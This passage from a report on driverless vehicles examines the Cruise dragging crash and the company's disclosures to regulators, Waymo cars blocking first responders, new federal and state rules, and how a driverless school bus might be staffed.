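7. Preserve the data, starting with the video from just before the impact until the final stop.
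8. Move only when police or firefighters at the scene give clearance. After a minor crash a remote worker could give it, once everybody involved is visibly clear of the car.

A car on a railway crossing may have to move sooner, but a person should make that decision if there is time.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, failed at the second step on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) published two reports that it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the causes of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators.

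At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan and the Cruise robotaxi set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's path and later fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
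|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| 1.17 before | She comes off the Nissan |
| 0.78 before | She lands in front of the robotaxi |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It sets off again, with her underneath |
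| 5.8 after | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to command braking the moment she landed, and a human driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

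The dragging was avoidable. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit and on which side of the car, then chose a response. The lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a side collision. It therefore ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

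For this decision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its difficulty in classifying the woman made no difference. The rules allowed the car to drive on after a side collision with what might be a person, although a person hit this way can also end up under a wheel. More accurate sensing would have prevented this dragging. A simple rule that the car stays put after any contact with a possible person would also have prevented it, and would work even when the sensing is poor.

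A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not track them. It stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a fault. Otherwise the car could have travelled up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

### What the remote staff saw

The car sent Cruise's remote centre in Arizona a three-second clip with sound, according to the timeline in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Three minutes later it sent a 14-second video that ended before the pull-over. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one remote worker saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and that another saw the car already pulling over. Neither worker spoke to Quinn Emanuel.

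Even a worker who understood the clip immediately could not have prevented the dragging. The car paused for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off, and seven seconds later it had stopped for good. Exponent's timings indicate that a person would not have had time to rate the crash a "minor collision", although notes from a Cruise meeting attribute that rating to the remote staff. The remote centre could have helped afterwards by telling the fire crew that a woman was trapped and keeping the car from moving again. Firefighters freed her with heavy rescue tools at 9:40 p.m.

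Anyone who looked closely at the centre's data could have seen what had happened. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer worked out from it that the car had driven on with the woman underneath. The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. A company should have an alert that goes out as soon as the crash video is ready, and a named person who must watch the video to the end.

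### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed the regulators on 3 October. In the meetings with NHTSA and California's DMV, an engineer tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its written report to NHTSA that afternoon. Its press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, although senior managers already knew it hadn't.

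Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees intended to mislead them. Prosecutors still charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, and the company accepted responsibility in November 2024, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if it broke the agreement within three years.

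The business consequences were much larger. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and within days the company paused driverless operations everywhere. It recalled 950 systems and wrote new software that would have kept the car still. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff.

The day after the crash, engineers had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cars rarely throw pedestrians in front of other cars, but people also end up under vehicles in more ordinary crashes, where the faulty response would have been just as dangerous.

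### A child in Santa Monica

The response was better on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight.

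The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further along the street, where it waited for the police. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo stayed still until a person had assessed the situation. This case was also much easier, because the child had walked away and was clearly not under the car. The NTSB has not said how long the remote worker took to call 911 or how they checked that the way was clear. Moving the car before the police arrived reduced the danger from traffic but disturbed the scene, so investigators had to rely on video to establish where it had first stopped. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash.

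### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Staying still was the wrong response in Austin in the early hours of 1 March 2026, when a shooting in the city centre killed three people. A Waymo on its way to pick up a rider nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives timings from a bystander's video:

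- At the start, the car is blocking the street while people shout at it to move.
- After about 30 seconds, a police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car's side to contact Waymo.
- About 30 seconds later, he gets into the driver's seat.
- Over most of the next minute, he switches off the automation with Waymo's help and drives the car into a parking garage.

The ambulance looked for another route. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* reports that a spokesperson for the ambulance service said there was no significant effect on patient care.

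The officer followed the procedure in Waymo's guide, and it worked. But the car had blocked the street for at least 30 seconds before he arrived, and it would probably have stayed there longer if no officer had been free. Even after he reached Waymo's specialists, the quickest solution was for him to drive the car himself.

Firefighters also reported up to five other Waymos blocking emergency routes nearby between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m., according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. If there were six cars in all and each needed an officer for two minutes, they would have taken up 12 minutes of police time early in the response to a mass shooting.

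### Police officers as roadside staff

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six incidents in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo. In Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had turned traffic around, but a robotaxi could not turn. A Waymo worker called 911 and asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters to move its* also reports the request to drive the car away.

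Waymo has its own roadside team for trapped cars. Relying on officers instead is understandable if they were already there and the team was half an hour away, but it makes a public emergency service part of a private company's staffing plan. TechCrunch counted only the incidents it could find up to March 2026, so the true number may be higher. In another incident in June, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

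Before California approved wider robotaxi services in 2023, San Francisco officials had reported dozens of the cars stopping and blocking traffic (Fortune, 2025). Mary Ellen Carroll, who leads the city's emergency department, testified that during the blackout in December 2025, police had to help clear stuck Waymos from at least four junctions, and a city employee who phoned the company spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism. She objected to her staff acting as roadside assistance.

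In March 2026, first responders from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators in a private meeting that Waymo's cars were getting worse. Carroll described "backsliding" on problems that had improved, according to a recording obtained by WIRED and reported in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Nicole Jones, an assistant police chief in San Francisco, said officers were frustrated at having to put their heads inside a car to talk to remote staff.

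These officials see the failures and seldom notice the cars that pull over correctly, and Waymo's fleet was growing fast. More incidents therefore do not prove that each car performs worse. But fire crews have to deal with the total number of incidents, so a company that doubles its fleet has to halve its failure rate to keep their workload the same.

Waymo has responded mainly by training first responders. It says it has trained more than 8,500 in person, from over 75 agencies. In December 2025 it launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which covers how to approach a car, free its passengers and disconnect its battery (GHSA, 2025). The training is useful, since the officer in Austin might have taken much longer without a procedure to follow, but it doesn't reduce the number of cars that get stuck.

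### The federal letter and the state rules

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched the fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Afterwards, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and left some people stuck for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled and several ran out of charge. Remote workers cannot guide a car out of the way if its battery is flat.

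Four days later Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases.

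He is right, at least for a fleet. An individual driver may rarely come across a major fire, but a company with thousands of cars in large cities should expect emergency scenes all the time. Each scene is different, which makes the engineering hard, but a company should still have a plan.

In the letter, NHTSA promised only to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear solutions, though news reports treated that date as a deadline for the solutions themselves. The letter named no company or specific penalty, but Morrison said the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to deal with serious safety concerns. A week later, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the pattern, and Waymo declined to comment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

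The agency is also drafting new safety guidance and performance standards for automated vehicles (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). Later in July it said it was speeding up the standards, according to Tsipursky, who wants them to specify what a remote helper may authorise and how quickly a regulator can withdraw that power. Incidents continued, and on 14 September an empty Waymo got into a slow stand-off with a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway in Austin (AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*).

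The states have moved faster. Texas announced rules in June 2026 that require robotaxi fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Centrum.cz reports that Texas law also makes the owner or permit holder responsible for traffic offences while the automated system is on, and that the state can restrict or revoke the permit.

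San Francisco's police could not use their normal ticketing procedure for a car with no driver. Since 1 July 2026, Centrum.cz reports, police in California can instead issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance". The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could have been hurt. The DMV can use the notice, which is not a fine, as grounds to restrict or suspend a service. The notices should also create a record of dangerous behaviour that crash statistics miss.

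The same rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a first responder's call and two minutes to get their cars out of an area once the authorities declare it off limits.

### When stopping does harm

Most driverless cars are built on the assumption that stopping is safe. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that stopping is safe only if everyone else can get around the stationary car. Stopping in a minimal risk condition lowers the chance that the car will drive into something, but it may leave the car in a live lane, where other drivers have to swerve around it or cannot see past it. The car may also block a street that an ambulance needs.

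Tandon and colleagues' examples include about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over during a severe storm, as they were meant to, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. For each case, the researchers ask whether the car failed to perceive the situation, chose a bad plan or lacked a way to carry out a better one.

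The cases show that a stopped car can cause serious trouble, but not how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues collected 11 entries from news reports, hearings and official documents, one of them about a delivery robot. Nobody recorded the stops that prevented a crash, so the list cannot show whether cars stop too readily.

They also say that a sudden stop made the Cruise crash worse, but according to Exponent's timeline, the woman was already under the car when it stopped, and the car injured her further by moving again to get out of traffic. A rule that always favours clearing the road would therefore be as dangerous as one that always favours stopping.

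A better rule would depend first on whether the car may have touched someone. If it may have, it should stay where it is until a person has checked, even if there is a siren behind it. If it has touched nobody and is blocking an emergency vehicle, it should make room immediately, at walking pace if necessary, even if that means mounting an empty kerb or giving up its pick-up. The hard cases are those where the software cannot determine whether there was contact, and in those it is worth having a remote worker look for a few seconds.

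Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand the people who direct traffic. They cite a system that recognised almost 97% of traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds, which means it misread about one in 33. It was tested under controlled conditions with standard gestures, and it is unclear how well such systems would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is half hidden behind a fire engine. Models that turn spoken instructions into a path for the car have mostly been tested in simulation or other restricted settings.

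A car that responds to gestures and speech also has to determine who has the authority to direct it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to make it. The required confidence should depend on the command. A car can stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, since stopping on a false order does little harm, but it should require strong evidence of authority before driving through a red light or leaving with a passenger on board.

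### Exclusion zones, hotlines and steering wheels

Until automated cars can reliably get out of the way on their own, people have to move them. Of the main remedies, only an exclusion zone can keep cars from arriving. The police or fire service draws an area on a map, and the company routes its cars around it. In Austin, a zone could have stopped the Waymo from going to a pick-up near the shooting, but only if somebody had drawn it within the first few minutes, when dispatchers have more urgent work. It would more likely have kept away the cars that firefighters reported later.

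A car doing 15 mph covers half a mile in two minutes, which is enough to leave a small zone if the roads are open. Two minutes does not help a car that cannot turn round, like the one in Redwood City. Companies should also direct riders to a pick-up point outside the zone, because someone fleeing a shooting may badly need a lift.

A hotline helps once a car is already in the way. California's 30-second limit on answering calls would have greatly helped the employee who spent nearly an hour on hold, if the company could have met it during a blackout. It would have saved little time in Austin, where the officer was in the driver's seat about half a minute after he arrived. A limit on the time until the road is clear would be better, because a company can answer promptly and still be unable to move the car.

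The fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, has asked for a common procedure for all makes, which would be the cheapest improvement. Every vehicle should have the contact code and door release in the same places and be immobilised in the same way. An officer should also be able to speak to the remote staff from outside the car. First responders would then need one course instead of one for each company, and would be less likely to make mistakes under pressure.

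None of this moves a car whose software is stuck. In Austin, a police officer had to move one manually, using its steering wheel. The officer needed Waymo's cooperation to switch off the automation, so even manual controls may depend on a working hotline. A physical key held by the emergency services would remove that dependence, though companies would have to guard against theft.

Some of the newest robotaxis, such as Tesla's Cybercab, have no manual controls, and federal regulators have proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in automated vehicles, as The Next Web notes. A remote driver could move such a car at low speed if the network is working, or a tow truck could move it if one is close enough. A regulator that approves such a car should ask the company to demonstrate, on a blocked street with the software switched off, that it can move the car out of the way within two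 or three minutes.

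## Staffing a driverless school bus

On most American school buses, the driver is the only adult on board. A company that automates the driving must decide who will look after the passengers, some of whom are five years old and cannot phone for help or find their way home. Remote staff and roadside crews can free a stuck vehicle but cannot reach a choking child in time.

### What a school bus driver does besides driving

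Much of the job is handling small problems. Mahanta (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Aren't Built for Student Transportation*, mentions a forgotten backpack, an unfamiliar adult approaching the vehicle and a child having a meltdown. These happen all the time on a school run, though engineers might call them edge cases. Mahanta is an executive at HopSkipDrive, which sells school rides with human drivers, so she has a commercial reason to stress what driverless rides lack, but her examples are realistic.

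The table lists a driver's main duties and who else could do them.

| Duty | Software | Remote worker | Attendant | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who boards | Can read a card or match a face to a list | Can settle unclear cases by video | Yes | A child takes the wrong bus, or a stranger gets on |
| Watching children cross the road | Can detect traffic and sound a warning | Usually too slow | Yes, from the door or the kerb | A passing car, or the bus itself, hits a child |
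| Keeping order | Can detect an open seat belt or an empty seat | Can speak to pupils but not separate them | Yes | Bullying, fights, and falls when the bus brakes |
| Helping disabled pupils | Can work a ramp or lift | Can only give advice | Yes, with training | A pupil cannot board, or a loose wheelchair tips over |
| Giving first aid | Can alert the remote centre | Can call 911 and talk an older pupil through it | Yes, with training | A child who is choking gets no help for minutes |
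| Evacuating the bus | Can open the doors and play instructions | Can direct older pupils by loudspeaker | Yes | Children stay in the smoke or run into traffic |
| Handing young children to an adult | Can check a code on the adult's phone | Can compare the adult with a photograph | Yes | A five-year-old stands alone at the stop |
| Looking for sleeping children | Can check every seat with cameras and sensors | Can look through the cameras | Yes, by walking to the back | A child stays in a parked bus in dangerous heat or cold |

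Software could be better than a person at finding sleeping children, because a tired driver may forget to walk to the back of the bus. But sensors may miss a small child lying on the floor, so any adult on board should look too.

Helping children cross the road is much harder to automate. In the 2025–26 school year, vehicles struck and killed five US children who were getting on or off a school bus, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. A child who has to cross usually waits in front of the bus until the driver checks the traffic and signals. If a car then fails to stop, the driver can sound the horn or shout. A car at 40 mph travels 54 metres in three seconds, so a remote worker who needs three seconds to notice it and speak will often be too late. Software can sound a warning sooner, but a six-year-old who hears it may freeze or run the wrong way.

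Route planners can avoid much of this danger by letting children off only on their own side of the road. Teague, a design consultancy in Seattle, based a concept vehicle on this idea. *Pupil Transportation Experts Remain Open, Cautious as Autonomous Projects Advance* (Schlosser, 2018) reports that the vehicle would have doors on both sides and collect each pupil at the kerb outside their home, so it might not need stop arms. But small vehicles carry few children each, so a district that put an attendant in every one would need far more adults than it now has drivers.

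Staffing also depends on the pupils' ages and needs. Sixteen-year-olds do not need a parent to meet them, and most could leave a smoky bus without help. A pupil who has seizures or uses a wheelchair may need a trained adult at any age.

### The Babcock Ranch pilot

The best-documented driverless school run in the United States lasted five Fridays. The transport company Transdev already ran automated shuttles at weekends for residents of Babcock Ranch, a planned town near Fort Myers, Florida. On 21 September 2018, it began using one of them to take pupils to a local charter school.

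The vehicle was an EasyMile EZ10, an electric shuttle for 12 people. The same pupils, five at most, rode it each week, travelling three blocks in the morning and back in the afternoon. Their parents had given specific permission. On other days the children walked or cycled.

The shuttle stayed on private roads and went no faster than 8 mph, according to the company statement in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating*. A Transdev manager had earlier told Schlosser that its standard cruising speed was 12 mph.

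A background-checked Transdev employee rode along on every trip, but descriptions of the job differ. METRO Magazine's *Transdev, Babcock Ranch unveil first autonomous school shuttle* (2018) reports that the attendant would keep the pupils comfortable and answer their questions about the technology. The manager told Schlosser that the attendant supervised the pupils, while the company called the attendant a "safety monitor" in its later statement. A spokeswoman for the town's developer compared the job to that of an elevator operator.

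This vagueness probably did no harm with five children travelling at walking or cycling speed. On a full-size bus in traffic, the company would have to decide whether the attendant should watch the children or the road. Transdev also said it would explore running without an attendant once automated vehicles were common, which suggests it saw the role partly as a way to reassure a public new to the technology.

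On 17 October, NHTSA ordered Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren immediately. In March the agency had let the company import the shuttle temporarily for testing and demonstration. Transdev had not disclosed that it would use the vehicle for a school run, and the shuttle did not comply with federal safety standards. NHTSA called the use unlawful and warned that it could fine the company, cancel the import permission or make it export the shuttle.

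Transdev replied that it had understood its approval to cover adults and children on the same route. It said the planned six-week pilot had run safely "without any issues", and that it had ended the pilot a week early out of deference to the regulator.

Transdev had been careful not to call the shuttle a school bus. It argued that school bus rules did not apply because neither the school nor its district took part, and Florida's education department said it had no jurisdiction over a private company on private property. But the federal definition depends on use and covers a bus "likely to be used significantly" to take pupils to or from school, according to the letter quoted in Schlosser (2018), *NHTSA Directs Operator of Driverless Shuttle to Stop Transporting Children*. Transdev could dispute whether one day a week was significant, but the shuttle was yellow and had "school" on its front.

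Transdev's better argument was that families had used the same shuttle at weekends for months, so the Friday trips added little physical danger. Even so, a child riding to school without a parent needs more from the attendant than a child on a family outing. NHTSA said if it had known about the plan, it would have considered whether the children needed extra protection.

The order did not follow an injury, and NHTSA did not criticise the attendant. Five pupils making two trips a day for five days would make at most 50 passenger trips, far too few to show that the arrangement was safe.

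### The rules since 2018

No driverless service dedicated to schoolchildren appears to have run since. *Driverless Vehicles Should Replace the School Bus* (Miller and Riggs, October 2026) still argues for one as a future step. It makes a strong case that the present system serves some children badly. In Madison County, North Carolina, the first high-school pupil on the bus in 2023 boarded at 4:51 a.m. and reached school at 8:04. The state had 1,278 school bus driver vacancies in September 2026. Riggs works for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so he is not neutral either.

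A US operator would need a vehicle that met the federal school bus standards, or an exemption from them. The vehicle would also have to meet any state rules on which vehicles may carry pupils. Charlie Hood, who then led the association of state school transport directors, told Schlosser in 2018 that most states had such rules but had probably not updated them for automated vehicles.

Under federal rules, a vehicle is a bus only if it is designed for more than ten people, so a robotaxi that takes four pupils to school does not have to meet school bus standards. It would lack the warning lights and stop arm that protect children at an ordinary bus stop. States should close this loophole before companies start selling regular school runs in small vehicles.

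In August 2026, while NHTSA worked on its new standards, school transport leaders were still asking whether automated vehicles could operate safely around stopped buses, according to School Bus Fleet.

The bus industry's forecasts have been cautious. Steve Simmons, then president-elect of a national association of school transport managers, predicted in 2018 that automated school transport would be limited to small pilots for the next ten years. He represented people whose work it might replace, but so far he has been right. Hood called the lack of an adult on board a "huge hurdle". Dan Kobussen, vice-president of a Wisconsin bus company, looked forward to automation that would keep drivers on board but let them spend less time on the road and more on the students.

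### What parents say they would allow

Psychologists tested attitudes to driverless school buses in two online experiments. In the first, 50 Americans imagined that their child could get to school only by a 30-minute bus ride with about 40 other children. Participants rated how willing they were to let their child ride, from −2 to 2. The average was 0.68 for a bus with a licensed driver and −0.51 for a driverless one.

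The second experiment had 610 participants in the United States and India. The driverless bus scored lower in every group, with the largest gap among American women (1.71 points) and the smallest among Indian women (0.40). The participants were paid online workers and apparently did not have to be parents. The scenario did not mention an adult on the driverless bus, so participants may have objected to the lack of supervision as much as to the software.

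Most other researchers have asked about a child alone in an automated car. Safe Ride News' *Will Parents Let Children Ride Alone in AVs* (2019) describes Hand and Lee's survey of 1,335 people, in which 42% said they would never let their child ride without an adult and 7% said they definitely would. Parents were less willing than people without children.

In *Key factors associated with Australian parents' willingness to use an automated vehicle*, Koppel, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 775 parents a similar question about their youngest child. Of these parents, 43.5% answered "never", almost the same share as in the earlier survey. The other 56.5% included parents who said they would be hesitant. Parents generally wanted a camera, a microphone and a way to summon help if the car broke down.

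In Lee and Mirman's *Parents' perspectives on using autonomous vehicles to enhance children's mobility* (2018), mothers had more concerns than fathers, and parents of younger children had more concerns than parents of older children.

Patrice Tremoulet and her colleagues had 19 parents of children aged 8 to 16 ride in a driving simulator in automated mode, then interviewed them. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Self-Driving Vehicles and Child Passenger Safety* reports that 63% (12 parents) would be comfortable in an automated car alone or with their child, but only 21% (four parents) would let the child ride alone.

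In Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Ensuring Safety of Children in Self-driving Vehicles*, parents had to choose how they would send a child. Eleven preferred public transport, five an automated vehicle and two a taxi, while one rejected all three. Two parents wanted the vehicle to go to a designated safe place, such as a police station or public library, if it could not complete the trip. The paper lists industry mentors from Honda, Volkswagen and the car supplier Lear. These companies would benefit from a market for such rides, although the results do little to support the idea.

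Nearly all these respondents were judging something they had never tried. Only 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). People may worry less as the cars become familiar. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas with Waymo service worried more about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. However, people in cities with robotaxis may have differed from the rest of the country before the cars arrived. The same survey found much lower acceptance among parents asked about their children.

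### Children already riding alone

Some parents already let their teenagers ride in driverless cars without an adult, which goes further than the surveys would suggest. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* describes a San Francisco family whose daughter needed to get across town on a Saturday evening while her mother was at an event and her father was looking after her brother. Her parents put the Waymo app on her phone and linked it to her father's account, and the ride cost $39.75. The mother said that sending a teenager by Waymo had become "totally acceptable" among her friends.

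It was also against the rules. Waymo offers accounts to riders aged 14 to 17 only in the Phoenix area, and riders in most other places must be 18 or travel with an adult, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Parents are using Waymo robotaxis as personal chauffeurs for their kids*.

Nobody appears to have surveyed a group of parents and then checked what they did, so it is unknown how well these surveys predict behavior. They probably understate how many parents will send a teenager when the alternative is a two-hour round trip, because parents can answer "never" in a survey without having to make the drive. But sending a teenager across town doesn't show that a parent would put a six-year-old on a driverless bus. Surveys may be a better guide to that decision than teenagers' trips are, at least until a real service exists.

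The dispute has reached California's Public Utilities Commission, where the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint against Waymo over minors in March 2026. The union has been organising ride-hailing drivers, who compete with robotaxis. Its *Appendix to Complaint* (Service Employees International Union, 2026) includes the plans Uber and Lyft gave the commission in 2016 for keeping unaccompanied minors out of their cars.

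Both plans relied heavily on drivers. Uber's drivers could ask riders to confirm their age and report a suspected minor, and Lyft's checked that the passenger matched the name and picture in the app. A robotaxi has nobody at the kerb to make these checks. A remote worker can look through the cabin camera but cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

Uber also recognised that enforcing the ban could put a child at risk. A driver who arrived to find a minor alone at night might reasonably complete the trip and report it afterwards. Waymo should likewise complete the trip when its staff discover a child in a car, and keep a remote worker in contact until the child is safe. The company can then deal with the account holder.

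When parents ignore a ban on children riding alone, the company does not know that the passenger is a child, so it cannot contact a parent or give the trip extra attention. Supervised accounts for older teenagers, with a parent's details on file, seem safer than a ban that many families break. They do not solve the problem for a young child, who may have no phone and may not understand why the car has stopped.

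### Three ways to staff the bus

A driverless school bus could carry an attendant who can also drive, carry one who cannot, or rely on remote supervision alone.

Automated public buses are mostly staffed by people who can drive. Volkswagen minibuses in Berlin were due to carry passengers in 2026 with safety drivers on board (Urban Transport Magazine, *BVG launches into the future with autonomous shuttles*). Munich planned the same for a city bus that autumn (Busworld Europe, *MAN automates eBus for pilot operation in Munich*). In Busan, South Korea, a late-night automated bus carried a safety officer and at most 15 passengers, all seated (Asia Business Daily, *Autonomous Bus on Naeseong~Jungdong BRT Section Launches "Late-Night Passenger Transport Service"*, 2026).

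The staff on board still have to drive at times. Fortune (2023) describes a shuttle without a steering wheel on San Francisco's Treasure Island that carried an attendant with a handheld controller. During a press ride, the attendant used manual control to steer around a utility truck blocking part of the road.

In a 2024 trial in the Japanese city of Tottori, a bus drove itself for 95.3% of the distance, up from 80.2% the year before, according to the city's report. A human driver drove the rest, an average of about 230 metres per trip on the 4.8-kilometre route. The city concluded that many problems remained before the bus could run without staff. A school bus with the same performance and an attendant who could not drive would repeatedly get stuck with children on board.

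An attendant who can drive solves that problem but creates two others. The district would presumably still need to hire someone with a commercial licence and a school bus qualification, which it has trouble doing. If the automated system needs supervision, the attendant has to watch the road and cannot also deal with a fight in the back row.

On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant on each train closes the doors and helps passengers, and can also drive if the automation fails. The attendant can walk through the train because the track is closed to other traffic and the system does not need anyone to watch it.

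An attendant who cannot drive can give the children full attention, provided the bus handles all the traffic on its route and stops safely when something goes wrong. If the bus does stop, the attendant can keep the children calm while a remote worker or roadside crew gets it moving. A 20-minute wait that could be dangerous for young children on their own is only a nuisance with an attendant aboard.

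Remote supervision alone has worked for years on metros in Copenhagen and on several lines in Paris, where trains run without staff on board. But these trains have their own tracks, and passengers get off at a platform where other adults are usually present and staff can reach them. School bus passengers get off next to moving cars. The metros' record therefore supports remote supervision inside a well-designed vehicle, but is little evidence that it would keep children safe at a bus stop.

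On the road, remote supervision of buses is still at an early stage. The Japanese city of Komatsu set up a system for monitoring two buses at once, according to its progress report (2025). The Swiss roads office, ASTRA, lists another pilot in its *Übersicht über laufende Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026). In that pilot's final phase, a vehicle limited to 30 km/h covers its whole route under remote supervision.

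For young children, the best long-term choice is the second arrangement, in which an attendant looks after them and never has to drive. No operator has yet shown that a full-size school bus can work this way in ordinary traffic. Until one does, a trial should carry both a safety driver who only watches the road and an attendant who only looks after the children. Remote supervision alone might suit a few older teenagers in a small vehicle, but not a bus with 40 primary-school pupils.

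### What an attendant would save

The recommended trial would cost more than an ordinary bus, and even a mature service with an attendant might save very little. Suppose a driver earns $22 an hour, an attendant $17 and a remote worker $30. Each bus runs five hours a day on 180 school days, or 900 hours a year, and one remote worker covers ten buses. These wages are invented and exclude benefits.

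| Staff | Cost per bus-hour | Cost per bus-year | Saving per bus-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | $22 | $19,800 | – |
| Attendant who can drive, on a driver's wage | $22 | $19,800 | $0 |
| Attendant who cannot drive, plus a remote worker | $20 | $18,000 | $1,800 |
| Remote worker only | $3 | $2,700 | $17,100 |

The $1,800 would almost certainly be too little to pay for the sensors, software, mapping and roadside crew. If the remote worker covered only two buses, as in Komatsu's system, remote supervision would cost $15 an hour, and the bus with an attendant would cost $9,000 a year more than one with a driver. School buses also run at about the same time, so a district could not share its remote workers between routes during the day.

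Labour makes up 60% to 70% of the operating cost of Seoul's city buses, according to a student presentation by Juchan Kim (2026). This is weak evidence for American school buses, which run for far fewer hours. But if the same share applied, staffing the bus with the attendant and remote worker in the example would cut the total cost by about 6%, before counting the cost of automation. Kim also gives a daily cost of about 663,000 won for an automated bus in Seoul, compared with 486,000 for an ordinary neighbourhood bus and 866,000 for a full-size city bus. On these figures, an automated bus would save money if it replaced a full-size bus, but not if it replaced a neighbourhood bus.

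Almost all of the possible savings come from removing the last adult from the bus. A company may therefore promise an attendant to win approval and later ask to remove the attendant, as Transdev said it might. The permit should state what evidence would justify that change.

An attendant could still be worthwhile where a district cannot find drivers however much it spends. Miller and Riggs report that training for a first commercial licence of the kind a bus driver needs costs $900 to $1,200 at a community college and $3,000 to $4,000 at a private centre. North Carolina offers the training free to applicants sponsored by a school district but still has vacancies. An attendant would not need that licence, so the district could recruit from more people.

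Buses that already carry an aide as well as a driver, often for disabled pupils, offer a larger saving. Replacing only the driver with automation would save the example district $19 an hour after paying for remote supervision. But the aide would then be the only adult on board, and a second may be needed to lift a child or hold the door during an evacuation.

### The attendant's job

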